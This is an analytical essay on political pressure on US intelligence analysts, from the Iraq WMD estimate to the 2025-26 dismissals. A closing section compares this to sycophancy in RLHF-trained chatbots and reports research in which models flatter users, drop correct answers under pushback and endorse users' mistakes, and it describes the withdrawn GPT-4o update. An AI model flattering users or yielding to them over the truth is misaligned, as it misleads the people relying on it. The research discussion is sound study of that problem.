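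These groups were less independent than they appear. The witness was Davis, as Davis acknowledges, and Kerr sat on both task forces. Also, we know about irrelevance mainly because readers complain about it. They are much less likely to complain about a mistaken report that supports their views, because they usually don't know it is wrong. Counting complaints will therefore make irrelevance look like the bigger danger whether or not it is.

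Robert Greenway of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes putting the customer first in *Reforming the President's Daily Brief and Restoring Accountability* (2024). Greenway complains that the agencies judge briefers by their relationships with readers and by whether they get those readers "hooked on the product", and that nobody grades the briefers on whether the assessments turned out to be true. Greenway would abolish the daily brief and let officials at about the level of assistant secretary commission reports from competing agencies. White House staff and aides to cabinet members would then review each series and recommend which to improve or end.

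Greenway also wants analysts to attach probabilities to their forecasts and have someone check them against events. This would give agencies a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reader's opinion. But another recommendation would give that opinion more weight. As a short-term corrective, Greenway would deny access to analysts and organizations that "flout Administration guidelines" and appoint agency heads who share the administration's priorities.

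In context, the guidelines seem to be about which subjects analysts cover. Greenway thinks analysts write too much about climate change and human rights, and an elected administration is entitled to choose what it reads about. But a warning on a subject the White House considers closed would also break such guidelines. And Greenway complains that competition for access has warped the agencies' incentives, so it is odd to propose access as the reward for good behavior.

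### The case for keeping some distance

Sherman Kent observed in 1949 that analysts who stay too far from policymakers lose the guidance they need, while those who get too close lose their independence. The balance is difficult because analysts learn what policymakers need and what they hope for in the same conversations. Studying the "personalities of consumers" helps analysts learn both, so it would also give yes-men the hints they depend on.

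The Brown commission conceded that analysts who knew their customers' preferences might conform to them "consciously or not". Davis reports that the commission considered the problem manageable, partly because several experts review almost every paper and not all of them know the reader's biases. That is a good safeguard, but it would work less well if everyone spent a third of their time getting to know the same officials.

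Whether officials should be involved in drafts is a harder question. John McMahon, a former deputy director of the CIA, described Casey to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence as open-minded, but objected that Casey had once asked a policymaker to comment on a draft estimate. "You don't suck the policymaker in," McMahon said. Yet the British arrangement that the Twentieth Century Fund's task force admired goes further than Casey did. An official who reads a draft may correct a factual error or point out that it misses the decision at hand, but afterwards it is hard to know whose judgment the paper contains.

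Advocates of closeness mostly answer that rigorous tradecraft will keep analysts honest. The Sihanoukville case suggests that rigor may not be enough. Ahern considers the CIA's methods more rigorous than those of the military analysts who came nearer the truth. The CIA's analysts went wrong by applying that rigor mainly to evidence they didn't like, and an evaluator who checked one paper at a time could easily have missed the pattern. But the case also shows the limits of distance, because the analysts' own preferences could affect their work without pressure from policymakers.

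Many practitioners think analysts should work closely with policymakers to choose questions but answer them independently. Mohr (2023), in *Toward a More Constructive Conversation between Policymakers and Intelligence Analysts*, accepts that intelligence is a customer-service business and asks policymakers for more feedback, but also tells them, "It's not our job to agree with you". When an officer at a military command said that everyone needed to "sing from the same sheet of music", Mohr politely objected. Curlee borrows the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's image of a membrane that lets questions and information through but stops policymakers from distorting the conclusion.

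This is probably the best simple rule, although analysts can sometimes tell from a question which answer the policymaker hopes for. When the White House asked about the Venezuelan gang in 2025, the analysts knew without being told which answer would be welcome.

### Four edits

Suppose analysts write a ten-page draft judging that an allied army will probably hold its capital after US troops leave, but may well lose the north. The official who will read it favors withdrawal and is tired of hearing about the north. An editor could shorten the paper to two pages while keeping both judgments and the main reasons. The editor could also replace it with a paper on the army's supply problems, drop it because the official will dismiss it, or change "probably hold" to "almost certainly hold" without any new evidence.

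None of the people above considered these edits, but their definitions imply the following answers to whether each would be politicization.

| Definition | Shorten the paper | Change the topic | Drop the paper | Strengthen the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman | No | If it buries the warning | Yes | Yes |
| Oliver | No | If meant to bury the warning | If meant to help the policy | If done to help the policy |
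| Kerr | No | No | No | If done deliberately to suit the policy |
| Glaudemans | No | If done to avoid a bad reaction | Yes | If done to avoid a bad reaction |
| Ford | No | If done to please | Yes | Yes |
| Betts | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if policy determined it |

These definitions all allow an editor to shorten a paper as long as the picture it gives stays the same. Curlee recalls an edit that changed the picture. In Baghdad in 2005, an hour before a call with the president, a general used Curlee's laptop to delete a graph that showed attacks rising. In the shortened briefing, "minimal progress became progress". Under most of these definitions, that edit would belong in the last column.

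They also agree that it is wrong for a manager to knowingly strengthen the judgment without evidence to help the policy. None of them would object if the editor had a new report or a better argument. They disagree about an editor who sincerely finds the stronger wording more persuasive and doesn't realize that the official's wishes are the reason. Oliver and Kerr would excuse that editor.

Whether changing the topic serves policymakers well depends almost entirely on the reason. Davis says officials have every right to change the question, so an editor who switches to supply problems because the official asked about them is doing the job well. Limberg's analysts also switched topics when they turned to long-term research, but they did it to stay out of trouble. An outsider comparing the lists of published papers might see no difference between the two cases.

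The sharpest disagreement is over dropping the paper. Kerr's definition permits it because nobody has changed a conclusion, and his worry about losing a policymaker by repeating a point suggests why an agency might do it. If the official has already understood the warning, another ten pages would waste time. But if the official would dismiss the paper only because it is unwelcome, dropping it is what Glaudemans and Ford objected to. Davis sensibly suggests finding out whether policymakers have heard the bad news and, if they have, supplementing it with analysis of what they can still do. The paper on supply problems would then accompany the warning instead of replacing it.

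Satisfaction ratings can't show whether an agency is serving policymakers or only pleasing them. When an editor drops an unwelcome paper, policymakers never receive a form asking about it, and the agency's average rating may rise as a result.

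## How much pressure to please has been documented since 1991?

The accounts of self-censorship that senators heard in 1991 were the recollections of individual analysts and managers from one CIA office. Since then, surveys have asked whole offices of analysts whether anyone distorted or suppressed their work, much as the agencies ask policymakers whether they are satisfied. Both kinds of survey can mislead, because a policymaker can be pleased with a report that is wrong and an analyst can feel censored by an editor who was right. The answers are more informative when someone also examines the reports and compares them with what happened. Investigators have done this for Iraq's weapons programs and, less completely, for the war against the Islamic State. No one has yet published such a review for the events of 2025 and 2026.

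### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones, and was rebuilding its nuclear program. US forces invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons or program. President George W. Bush then appointed the WMD Commission to find out how the agencies had gone wrong. Its members and staff read thousands of pages and interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials. The commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, blamed poor collection, weak checks on sources, and analysts who had let a reasonable suspicion about Saddam Hussein harden into a presumption.

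The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, and all the analysts it questioned denied that it had. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization, an in-house official who handles such complaints, had heard the same in confidential interviews while looking into why the agency was slow to revise its views. The commission also found no politicization under the CIA's broader definition, which includes slanting a judgment to please policymakers even if nobody has asked for it.

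This is good evidence that officials didn't dictate the estimate, but weaker evidence that their wishes had no effect, because analysts can't report a bias they haven't noticed. Bush also had not authorized the commission to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

The commission thought that some analysts had sensed that challenges to the accepted view would be unwelcome. The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, the post Pillar held, described a "zeitgeist" formed partly by the growing conviction that war was inevitable. But he didn't see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the intelligence they had. Energy Department analysts said that nobody had pressed them to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. But the commission also heard that the department did not want to "come out before the war and say" otherwise. Officials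 can withhold dissent in this way without being ordered to, so everyone involved can truthfully deny that there was an order.

In an April 2004 employee survey, 17 percent of analysts at the CIA center that analyzed foreign weapons programs said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent in the CIA's analytic directorate as a whole. The commission didn't say how many people answered, and if only 100 at the center did, chance could easily explain the gap. Still, the center had just made some of the worst errors in the agency's history, and its analysts complained no more than their colleagues elsewhere. Managers there may have become more tolerant by 2004, when the failure to find weapons was public. Or the analysts may have sincerely agreed with their managers, as they told the commission, and so not felt stifled.

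The few who came to disagree were treated worse. One analyst went to Iraq after the invasion and concluded that "Curveball", the main source on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories, had lied. When the analyst presented this conclusion in late 2003, the office director accused him of "making waves" and being "biased". By the analyst's account, the center then asked him to leave, and a colleague who wanted to reassess Iraq's chemical weapons was told to leave too. A former analyst said managers worried about how a reversal would look to the CIA's leadership and to "downtown", meaning policymakers.

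The CIA's inspector general gave other reasons for the delay, such as waiting for investigators in Iraq to finish and for a chance to question Curveball directly. The second reason no longer applied by May 2004, when the agency withdrew Curveball's reports. Ten months later, the center still hadn't published a reassessment of Iraq's biological weapons. So the clearest evidence of pressure in the affair concerns CIA managers after the invasion, and the CIA survey showed little sign of it.

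The commission rejected another complaint after checking it against documents. Two analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center believed that the officer in charge of the 2002 estimate had deliberately left out their more cautious view of Iraq's chemical stockpile. They put the stockpile at 10 to 100 metric tons, while the estimate allowed for up to 500. But the center's written comments on the draft had asked only for softer wording, such as "up to" 500 tons. The center also had several chances to add a dissent but didn't. The two analysts may have been sincere, and their estimate was better, but the commission found that nobody had suppressed it.

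### "Selling" the daily brief

The WMD Commission was harsher about the President's Daily Brief (PDB), although it saw only a limited selection of articles. These articles often did not indicate how uncertain their judgments were. Some cited several sources without making clear that the claim rested heavily on one of them, and some used information from a man whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator. The commission also found that titles were sometimes more alarming than the articles themselves.

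The WMD Commission wrote in its overview that the daily reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their customers, above all the president, interested. The commission inferred this motive from the style of the articles and didn't report that any writer had admitted to it. Keeping readers interested is also different from telling them what they want to hear, since a startling headline can hold the attention of a reader who would rather it were false. But in 2002 the effect was to overstate the case for a threat that the administration was already emphasizing, so the two were hard to separate.

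The brief could also mislead through repetition, like the stack of reports Pillar described. When an official asked the briefer a follow-up question, the answer usually appeared as another item in the same format, so one official's intense interest could make a subject look more important to other readers. The WMD Commission found that the staff also tended to return to whatever had interested the president last time. Several senior officials said they read the brief mainly to know what the president was hearing, so his interests would have spread to them too.

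The commission proposed that the new Director of National Intelligence oversee the brief and make sure it showed disagreements among agencies. It also wanted to replace "snappy" headlines with plain labels such as "North Korea-Nuclear", which would help readers find an article but do little to promote it.

### Central Command and the Islamic State

In 2015, analysts at Central Command, the military headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, complained that their superiors were changing reports to make the campaign against the Islamic State look more successful. President Obama had ordered air strikes against the group in 2014, after it seized much of northern and western Iraq.

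The Office of the Director of National Intelligence surveyed the command's analysts in 2015, and accounts of the results differ. CFJC Today's *Military did not distort intelligence reports on IS* reports that Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, said more than 40 percent of analysts believed there were problems with the integrity of the analysis and the process. The ACLJ, a conservative legal group, reported that 40 percent of those who answered had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. The Intercept (2024) cited a study that put the share at over 65 percent.

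These figures may come from different questions. The highest one covers analysts who blamed distortion on politicization, editorial disagreement, or a mismatch with the command's existing line, so it might include any analyst who has lost an argument with an editor. The 40 percent figure is more worrying if it describes personal experience, because those analysts were not repeating rumors about other offices. But even they were inferring a superior's intent from changes to their drafts.

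A task force of House Republicans examined the reports themselves and found that those approved by the command's leaders were typically more positive than the facts warranted and consistently more positive than other agencies' analysis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State* (2016). The task force also concluded that the Defense Department's public statements were more optimistic than the intelligence supported.

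Such a comparison is better evidence than a survey because it concerns what policymakers received. It can't show by itself that the more pessimistic agencies were right, but the Islamic State captured Ramadi in May 2015, nine months into the air campaign, which is hard to reconcile with a very positive picture. House Republicans also had an obvious interest in embarrassing Obama, so a second investigation was valuable.

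The Pentagon's inspector general investigated. At a 2017 U.S. House hearing, the chair said that 30 staff members had conducted 152 interviews and reviewed thousands of pages. Half of the 82 analysts they interviewed at the command's intelligence center believed that someone had distorted the intelligence, according to the International Business Times. The inspector general called this perception "troubling and widespread" but did not substantiate the most serious allegation, that intelligence had been falsified. The investigators found no "systematic or intentional distortion" and no misconduct. The Washington Times (2017) reported that they attributed some of the disputes to routine arguments between analysts and superiors, and to the rush of a new war.

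Both investigations could be right, because they answered different questions. The task force asked whether the reports were too positive, and the inspector general asked mainly whether leaders had made them so deliberately or systematically. If a general sincerely believes that the campaign is going well and demands more proof for bad news than for good, the reports will be too positive and analysts will feel that someone is distorting their work, but an investigator may find no misconduct. Pillar described this uneven scrutiny, and no public evidence rules it out here.

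Neither investigation could easily count reports that analysts never wrote. Gentry, quoted in The Intercept, described "politicization by omission" in the Obama years, in which analysts left issues out of regular updates because the results might displease superiors. This is one critic's account, but a survey about distorted reports would tend to miss such omissions.

### Two kinds of slant before the 2020 election

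On 6 January 2021, Barry Zulauf, the analytic ombudsman for all the US intelligence agencies, sent the Senate intelligence committee a report on how analysts had handled foreign threats to the 2020 election. Russia analysts complained that managers had delayed or held back their findings because policymakers did not welcome them. China analysts seemed reluctant to describe Chinese actions as interference. Zulauf found that some of them disliked the administration's policies and did not want their work to support them.

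The first complaint was about top-down politicization and the second about bottom-up politicization, both during the same election. Zulauf also found that the two groups used the words "influence" and "interference" differently, so readers could not safely compare Russia with China. This difference may have caused part of the apparent bias. Because Zulauf was responding to complaints rather than surveying a representative group, the report does not show how common either problem was.

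John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, used Zulauf's report to argue that the agencies had understated China's efforts to influence the 2020 election. Two months later, under President Biden, the agencies published an estimate that China had considered trying to change the result but had not tried. One senior intelligence officer dissented. Zulauf's findings gave good reason to recheck the work on China, but bias among the analysts would not by itself make their conclusions wrong.

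### Dismissals after an unwelcome answer

The best-documented pressure of 2025 concerned the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. In March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act on the grounds that the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. In April, the National Intelligence Council judged that the government probably was not directing the gang. The FBI partly disagreed because it believed some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

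The New York Times later reported emails in which Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked for changes so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. Most of the definitions of politicization from 1991 would cover a request made to avoid political damage, though a manager may reasonably ask for more evidence or a fuller account of a disagreement. The council did not change its main conclusion.

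In May Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and the deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that at least two of the people the administration fired had worked on the Venezuela assessment, which had contradicted the White House. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. If so, the damage would appear more in the council's later work than in that assessment.

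Later that month NBC News, citing anonymous sources, reported that Gabbard was considering turning the PDB into a video styled like a Fox News broadcast. Her office called the report false. Even if it was true, a video for a president who prefers watching to reading would be packaging in Betts's sense, and agencies have always adapted the brief to its main reader. The experience of 2002 suggests caution, though, because short items with striking headlines leave little room to express doubt, and television news relies on both.

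### The administration's case

The administration says earlier leaders politicized intelligence and that it is correcting this. Its main example is the January 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. Ratcliffe, by then director of the CIA, ordered a review and released it in July 2025. According to a summary of The Atlantic's *The 'Russia Hoax,' Revisited*, Ratcliffe objected to rushed drafting, the involvement of politically biased leaders, tight limits on who could see sensitive information, and too little review by other agencies.

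These are reasonable criticisms, and hurried drafting had also weakened the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The reviewers thought the CIA and FBI had been too confident in judging that President Putin wanted to help Trump win, but they did not reject the conclusion that Russia had interfered. The Republican-led Senate intelligence committee had examined the assessment in 2020 and reported that analysts felt no political pressure to reach a particular conclusion. The Atlantic article found little support in the review for the more serious charge that officials had acted in bad faith. As with Iraq, subtler pressure could still have influenced analysts without any orders, and the administration is as entitled to make that argument as its critics are.

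In February 2026 Ratcliffe retracted or ordered substantial revisions to 19 CIA products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had selected them from hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review led by the CIA's deputy director reached the same conclusion. The CIA (2026) said the 19 had failed to meet tradecraft standards or to be "independent of political consideration". It published redacted versions of three, on women in violent white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. The contraceptives report dates from July 2020, during Trump's first term.

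Some of the 19 may well have been poor. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026), a critic examined the paper on extremism and found its analysis strong. Readers can now judge three of the papers for themselves, which is more than most disputes over intelligence allow. But the selection is a problem because, in effect, the president's advisers went back over old reports and picked out the ones they found unsatisfactory. To show political bias, the reviewers would have had to apply the same standards to reports on subjects the administration likes and find that those did better. The CIA's announcement doesn't mention any such comparison.

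The announcement also cites two military operations as examples of the agency's "dedication to analytic excellence". Good intelligence can help an operation succeed, but providing it doesn't test whether analysts will tell a president that an operation is a bad idea.

### What analysts reported in 2025 and 2026

Each year, the CIA's ombudsman surveys people who work on analysis. In July 2026, Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic that the number worried about political influence on the agency's objectivity had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. Some respondents wrote that they felt pressured to reach preferred conclusions. The CIA has not released the results; Harris relied on several people familiar with them. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes his article at length.

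It is unclear how many of the thousands of eligible employees answered. Harris also gives no percentages in the quoted passage, and a rise from 5 to 10 percent would mean something different from a rise from 30 to 60 percent. Because the survey is voluntary, we can't be sure which way the result is biased. Angry employees may be more eager to answer, while frightened ones may prefer to leave no record. The comparison with earlier years is still useful if roughly the same sort of people answer each time.

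Respondents were especially unhappy that Gabbard had revoked the security clearances of more than three dozen current and former officials, many of whom had worked on the 2016 election investigation, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026). Respondents also mentioned the president's public misstatements about intelligence. These are good reasons for analysts to feel insecure, but they are not examples of altered reports.

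A second, legally required survey covers the wider intelligence workforce. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, told Reuters that in 2025 employees had begun to "feel very real political pressure". He also said there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitated to write on controversial topics. Himes has access to classified material, but he is also a political opponent of the administration, and neither the figures nor the examples are public. The Straits Times reports that he is trying to declassify other internal documents and plans to investigate both self-censorship and what he calls retaliatory firings.

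Gabbard cut the staff of the intelligence director's office by about 40 percent in 2025. After she resigned in June 2026, Trump appointed Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director. Within days, Pulte removed roughly 50 career and political staff, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Former CIA official Brian O'Neill took the appointment as a sign that the office might be serving a more political function, and suggested in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (2026) that it may no longer be competing to advise the president.

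The size of the cuts is poor evidence of politicization on its own. Some employees accepted paid offers to resign, and many people in both parties had long considered the director's office too big. Pulte's removals included political appointees, so they weren't simply a purge of independent analysts. The two dismissals after the Venezuela assessment are stronger evidence of pressure than the hundreds of other departures, because they followed a specific unwelcome judgment.

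### How a dismissal differs from a bad rating

A low satisfaction rating does an analyst very little harm. It may slightly lower a manager's opinion of the analyst, but a correct forecast can restore it. McCone rejected a pessimistic draft on Vietnam, and the analysts who wrote it were still at the agency when he apologized. An analyst who loses a job or a clearance may get nothing for being proved right, and the agency loses someone who was willing to disagree.

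Ratings also work slowly, through many small choices about wording and emphasis, while a dismissal can affect thousands of people who had no part in the disputed report. They don't know exactly what the offense was, so the safest response is to avoid the whole subject. Curlee argues that the agencies are learning from the firings and lost clearances that "silence is the only job security". If that is right, the result would be missing reports, as Himes suggests, more than flattering ones.

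The events of 2025 therefore do not prove that satisfaction surveys corrupt analysts, since nobody lost a job over a feedback form. But an agency can have a problem without dismissals. Central Command's analysts complained in large numbers, and there is no public record of mass firings there. The analysts who worked on Iraq before the war felt great pressure to produce reports quickly. They denied that political pressure had changed their judgments, but those judgments were still wrong.

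Surveys may become harder to interpret if people keep leaving. Suppose 300 of an office's 1,000 analysts say that politics is affecting their work. If 150 of them leave and everyone else stays, the share who say so falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent. An administration could call that decline a success even though nobody has changed their mind and no report has improved.

Investigators who look only for orders could also miss a slant caused by fear. The House committee could learn more by listing what the agencies published each month on Venezuela, Iran and other sensitive subjects, before and after the dismissals. Some of any decline would have innocent causes. Banco and Landay report that the CIA's break with the National Intelligence Council also reduced the number of joint assessments, including those on Iran. But staff shortages alone would not convincingly explain a decline limited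 to subjects on which the White House had strong opinions.

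## Do human approval ratings make AI systems sycophantic in the same way?

People's ratings can change an AI chatbot more directly than they change an analyst, though a chatbot has no job or security clearance to lose. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic ask people which of a chatbot's answers they prefer, then adjust the chatbot to give more answers like those. Many researchers think this encourages sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

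Researchers can also ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly, changing only what the user seems to want. This lets them see what it would have written for a reader who hoped for the opposite answer, a test nobody can run on an analyst.

### How a slight preference can become a strong habit

Chatbots run on language models, programs that produce text by giving each possible answer a probability. Developers train a model on huge amounts of text, then on examples of good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which predicts people's preferences by giving each answer a score, or reward. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, while penalizing it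 for moving too far from its starting behavior.

In the most widely used version of these scores, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, people should prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens if training strikes the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting behavior. Each answer's new probability is then proportional to

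starting probability × exp(*r*/*b*),

where *r* is the answer's reward and *b* is the strength of the restraint. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how a slight preference can have a large effect.

Suppose a user says something false, and the model can either agree or correct the user. The two answers are equally good in every other way, but agreement adds 0.24 to the reward, which means raters prefer the agreeing answer about 56 percent of the time. If *b* is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2.4), or about 11. A model that agreed half the time before training agrees about 92 percent of the time afterward. The table shows how the result depends on *b* and on how often the model agreed before training.

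| Agreement before training | After, strong restraint (*b* = 1) | After, weaker restraint (*b* = 0.1) | After, weakest restraint (*b* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 12% | 55% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 10% | 55% |

With strong restraint, the model in the first row agrees exactly as often as raters prefer agreement, but with weaker restraint it agrees far more often than that. A model that almost never agreed with the false claim to begin with is much harder to make sycophantic.

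By the same arithmetic, RLHF can also reduce sycophancy. If raters also reward correctness, and a correct answer gains 0.5, the agreeing answer ends up 0.26 behind. With *b* at 0.1, agreement falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent. RLHF makes whichever answer the reward model scores higher more likely, so its effect on sycophancy depends on which answer usually scores higher when the user is wrong.

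### The early evidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five chatbots to comment on an argument, a poem or a solution to a math problem, sometimes adding that the user really liked or disliked it. The chatbots gave warmer comments when the user liked the text and harsher ones when the user didn't. In another test, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The chatbots often apologized for correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

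Later models vary widely. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. GPT-4, which Sharma and colleagues had also tested, adopted the wrong answer 80 percent of the time, while the newer GPT-5 did so 4 percent of the time. Training a chatbot therefore doesn't inevitably make it give in to a confident user, although a model that resists this kind of pressure may still flatter people in other ways.

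To find out whether ratings were responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's raters had compared. They used GPT-4 to label the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, the basis for the 56 percent in the illustration. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful answers, and these two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

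Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. While Anthropic was training Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased toward what the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers generated up to 32 answers with a related model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, those answers gave in to users' mistakes less often. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

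The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with them with answers that corrected them. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. This comparison favored agreement, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, though agreement still scored higher 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder topics.

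These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. At least some of their mistakes probably came from being unable to tell a good argument from a bad one, rather than from wanting to be agreed with. An official rating a forecast often has the same difficulty and may also have a personal opinion to defend.

### What people think of a chatbot that takes their side

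The raters in that experiment judged answers to a mistake someone else had made, whereas policymakers judge reports that may contradict their own views. People rating conversations about themselves are a closer comparison.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people giving advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49 percent more often than the people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in an average of 51 percent of cases.

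The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a version that endorsed their behavior, and others got one that disapproved. Those who got the endorsing version were afterward about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

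Because the researchers controlled which version people saw, this is good evidence that endorsement itself raised the ratings. People also gave better ratings to advice that probably served them worse, although nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 conflicts. Participants often called the endorsing chatbots "objective" or "fair", so they may not have realized they were rewarding agreement.

The size of the effect may not carry over to intelligence, because hearing that you treated a friend badly hurts more than hearing that a foreign government will probably fall. But a president who has staked a career on a policy may take an unwelcome report on it personally. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral version, so part of the difference could reflect dislike of criticism.

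### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

The update had added a new source of reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI said these ratings were often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it thought that the update's changes had together weakened its main source of reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that using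 thumbs-up data at all is "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Before OpenAI released the update, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers inside the company thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call". An intelligence agency would make a similar mistake if it dismissed its own reviewers' doubts about a report because officials had enjoyed reading it.

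The case is stronger evidence that users' ratings misled OpenAI about the finished product than that they caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and didn't report a test that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It called its own explanation an "early assessment".

### How strong is the pull toward agreement?

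Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement with a false belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score.

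This finding helps explain why earlier results were mixed. As the researchers sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on the questions where the reward models scored it higher and fell on the others. The reward models scored correction higher on most questions, so training on their scores would often have made a model more honest, but they scored agreement higher on the other 30 to 40 percent.

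Training may make a model more sycophantic even when corrections score higher on average, because strong training depends heavily on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine-tenths of agreeing answers score 0 and one-tenth are so charming that they score 2. Agreeing answers then average only 0.2. If a model agrees half the time before training, it would agree about 38 percent of the time after training with *b* at 1. With stronger training, at a *b* of 0.1, it would agree more than 99 percent of the time, almost always using the charming answers. Analysts could similarly look for the one agreeable phrasing that impresses a reader, but they have far fewer attempts to find it.

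*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) is the most important challenge to the simple view that approval ratings make AI systems sycophantic. The researchers argue that earlier work often failed to separate sycophancy from justified agreement, since a good answer should agree with a user who is right. They used an AI grader, which matched human judgments about 92 percent of the time, to sort users' claims by validity and score how agreeable each answer was.

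They applied this to three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons, in which paid workers judged which answer was more helpful as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment has choices by people in five countries. For each collection, the researchers took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

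| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people only weakly preferred agreement, and in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest where agreement was justified. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred pushback when a moral or personal claim was invalid. These results are evidence against the idea that people simply like agreement and teach every model to flatter them.

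But the highest number in the table is for invalid moral and personal claims on Chatbot Arena, where people typically vote on answers to their own questions. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters favor agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, because they may share the mistake in it. The collections differ in many other ways, though, so the table can't confirm the conjecture.

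These figures can be compared with the 2023 ones because both studies used Anthropic's data. Excluding ties, people in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time, close to the 56 percent in the illustration. The studies differ less in the size of the preference than in its meaning. The earlier one adjusted for other qualities, such as truthfulness, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked separately at claims where agreement would be wrong.

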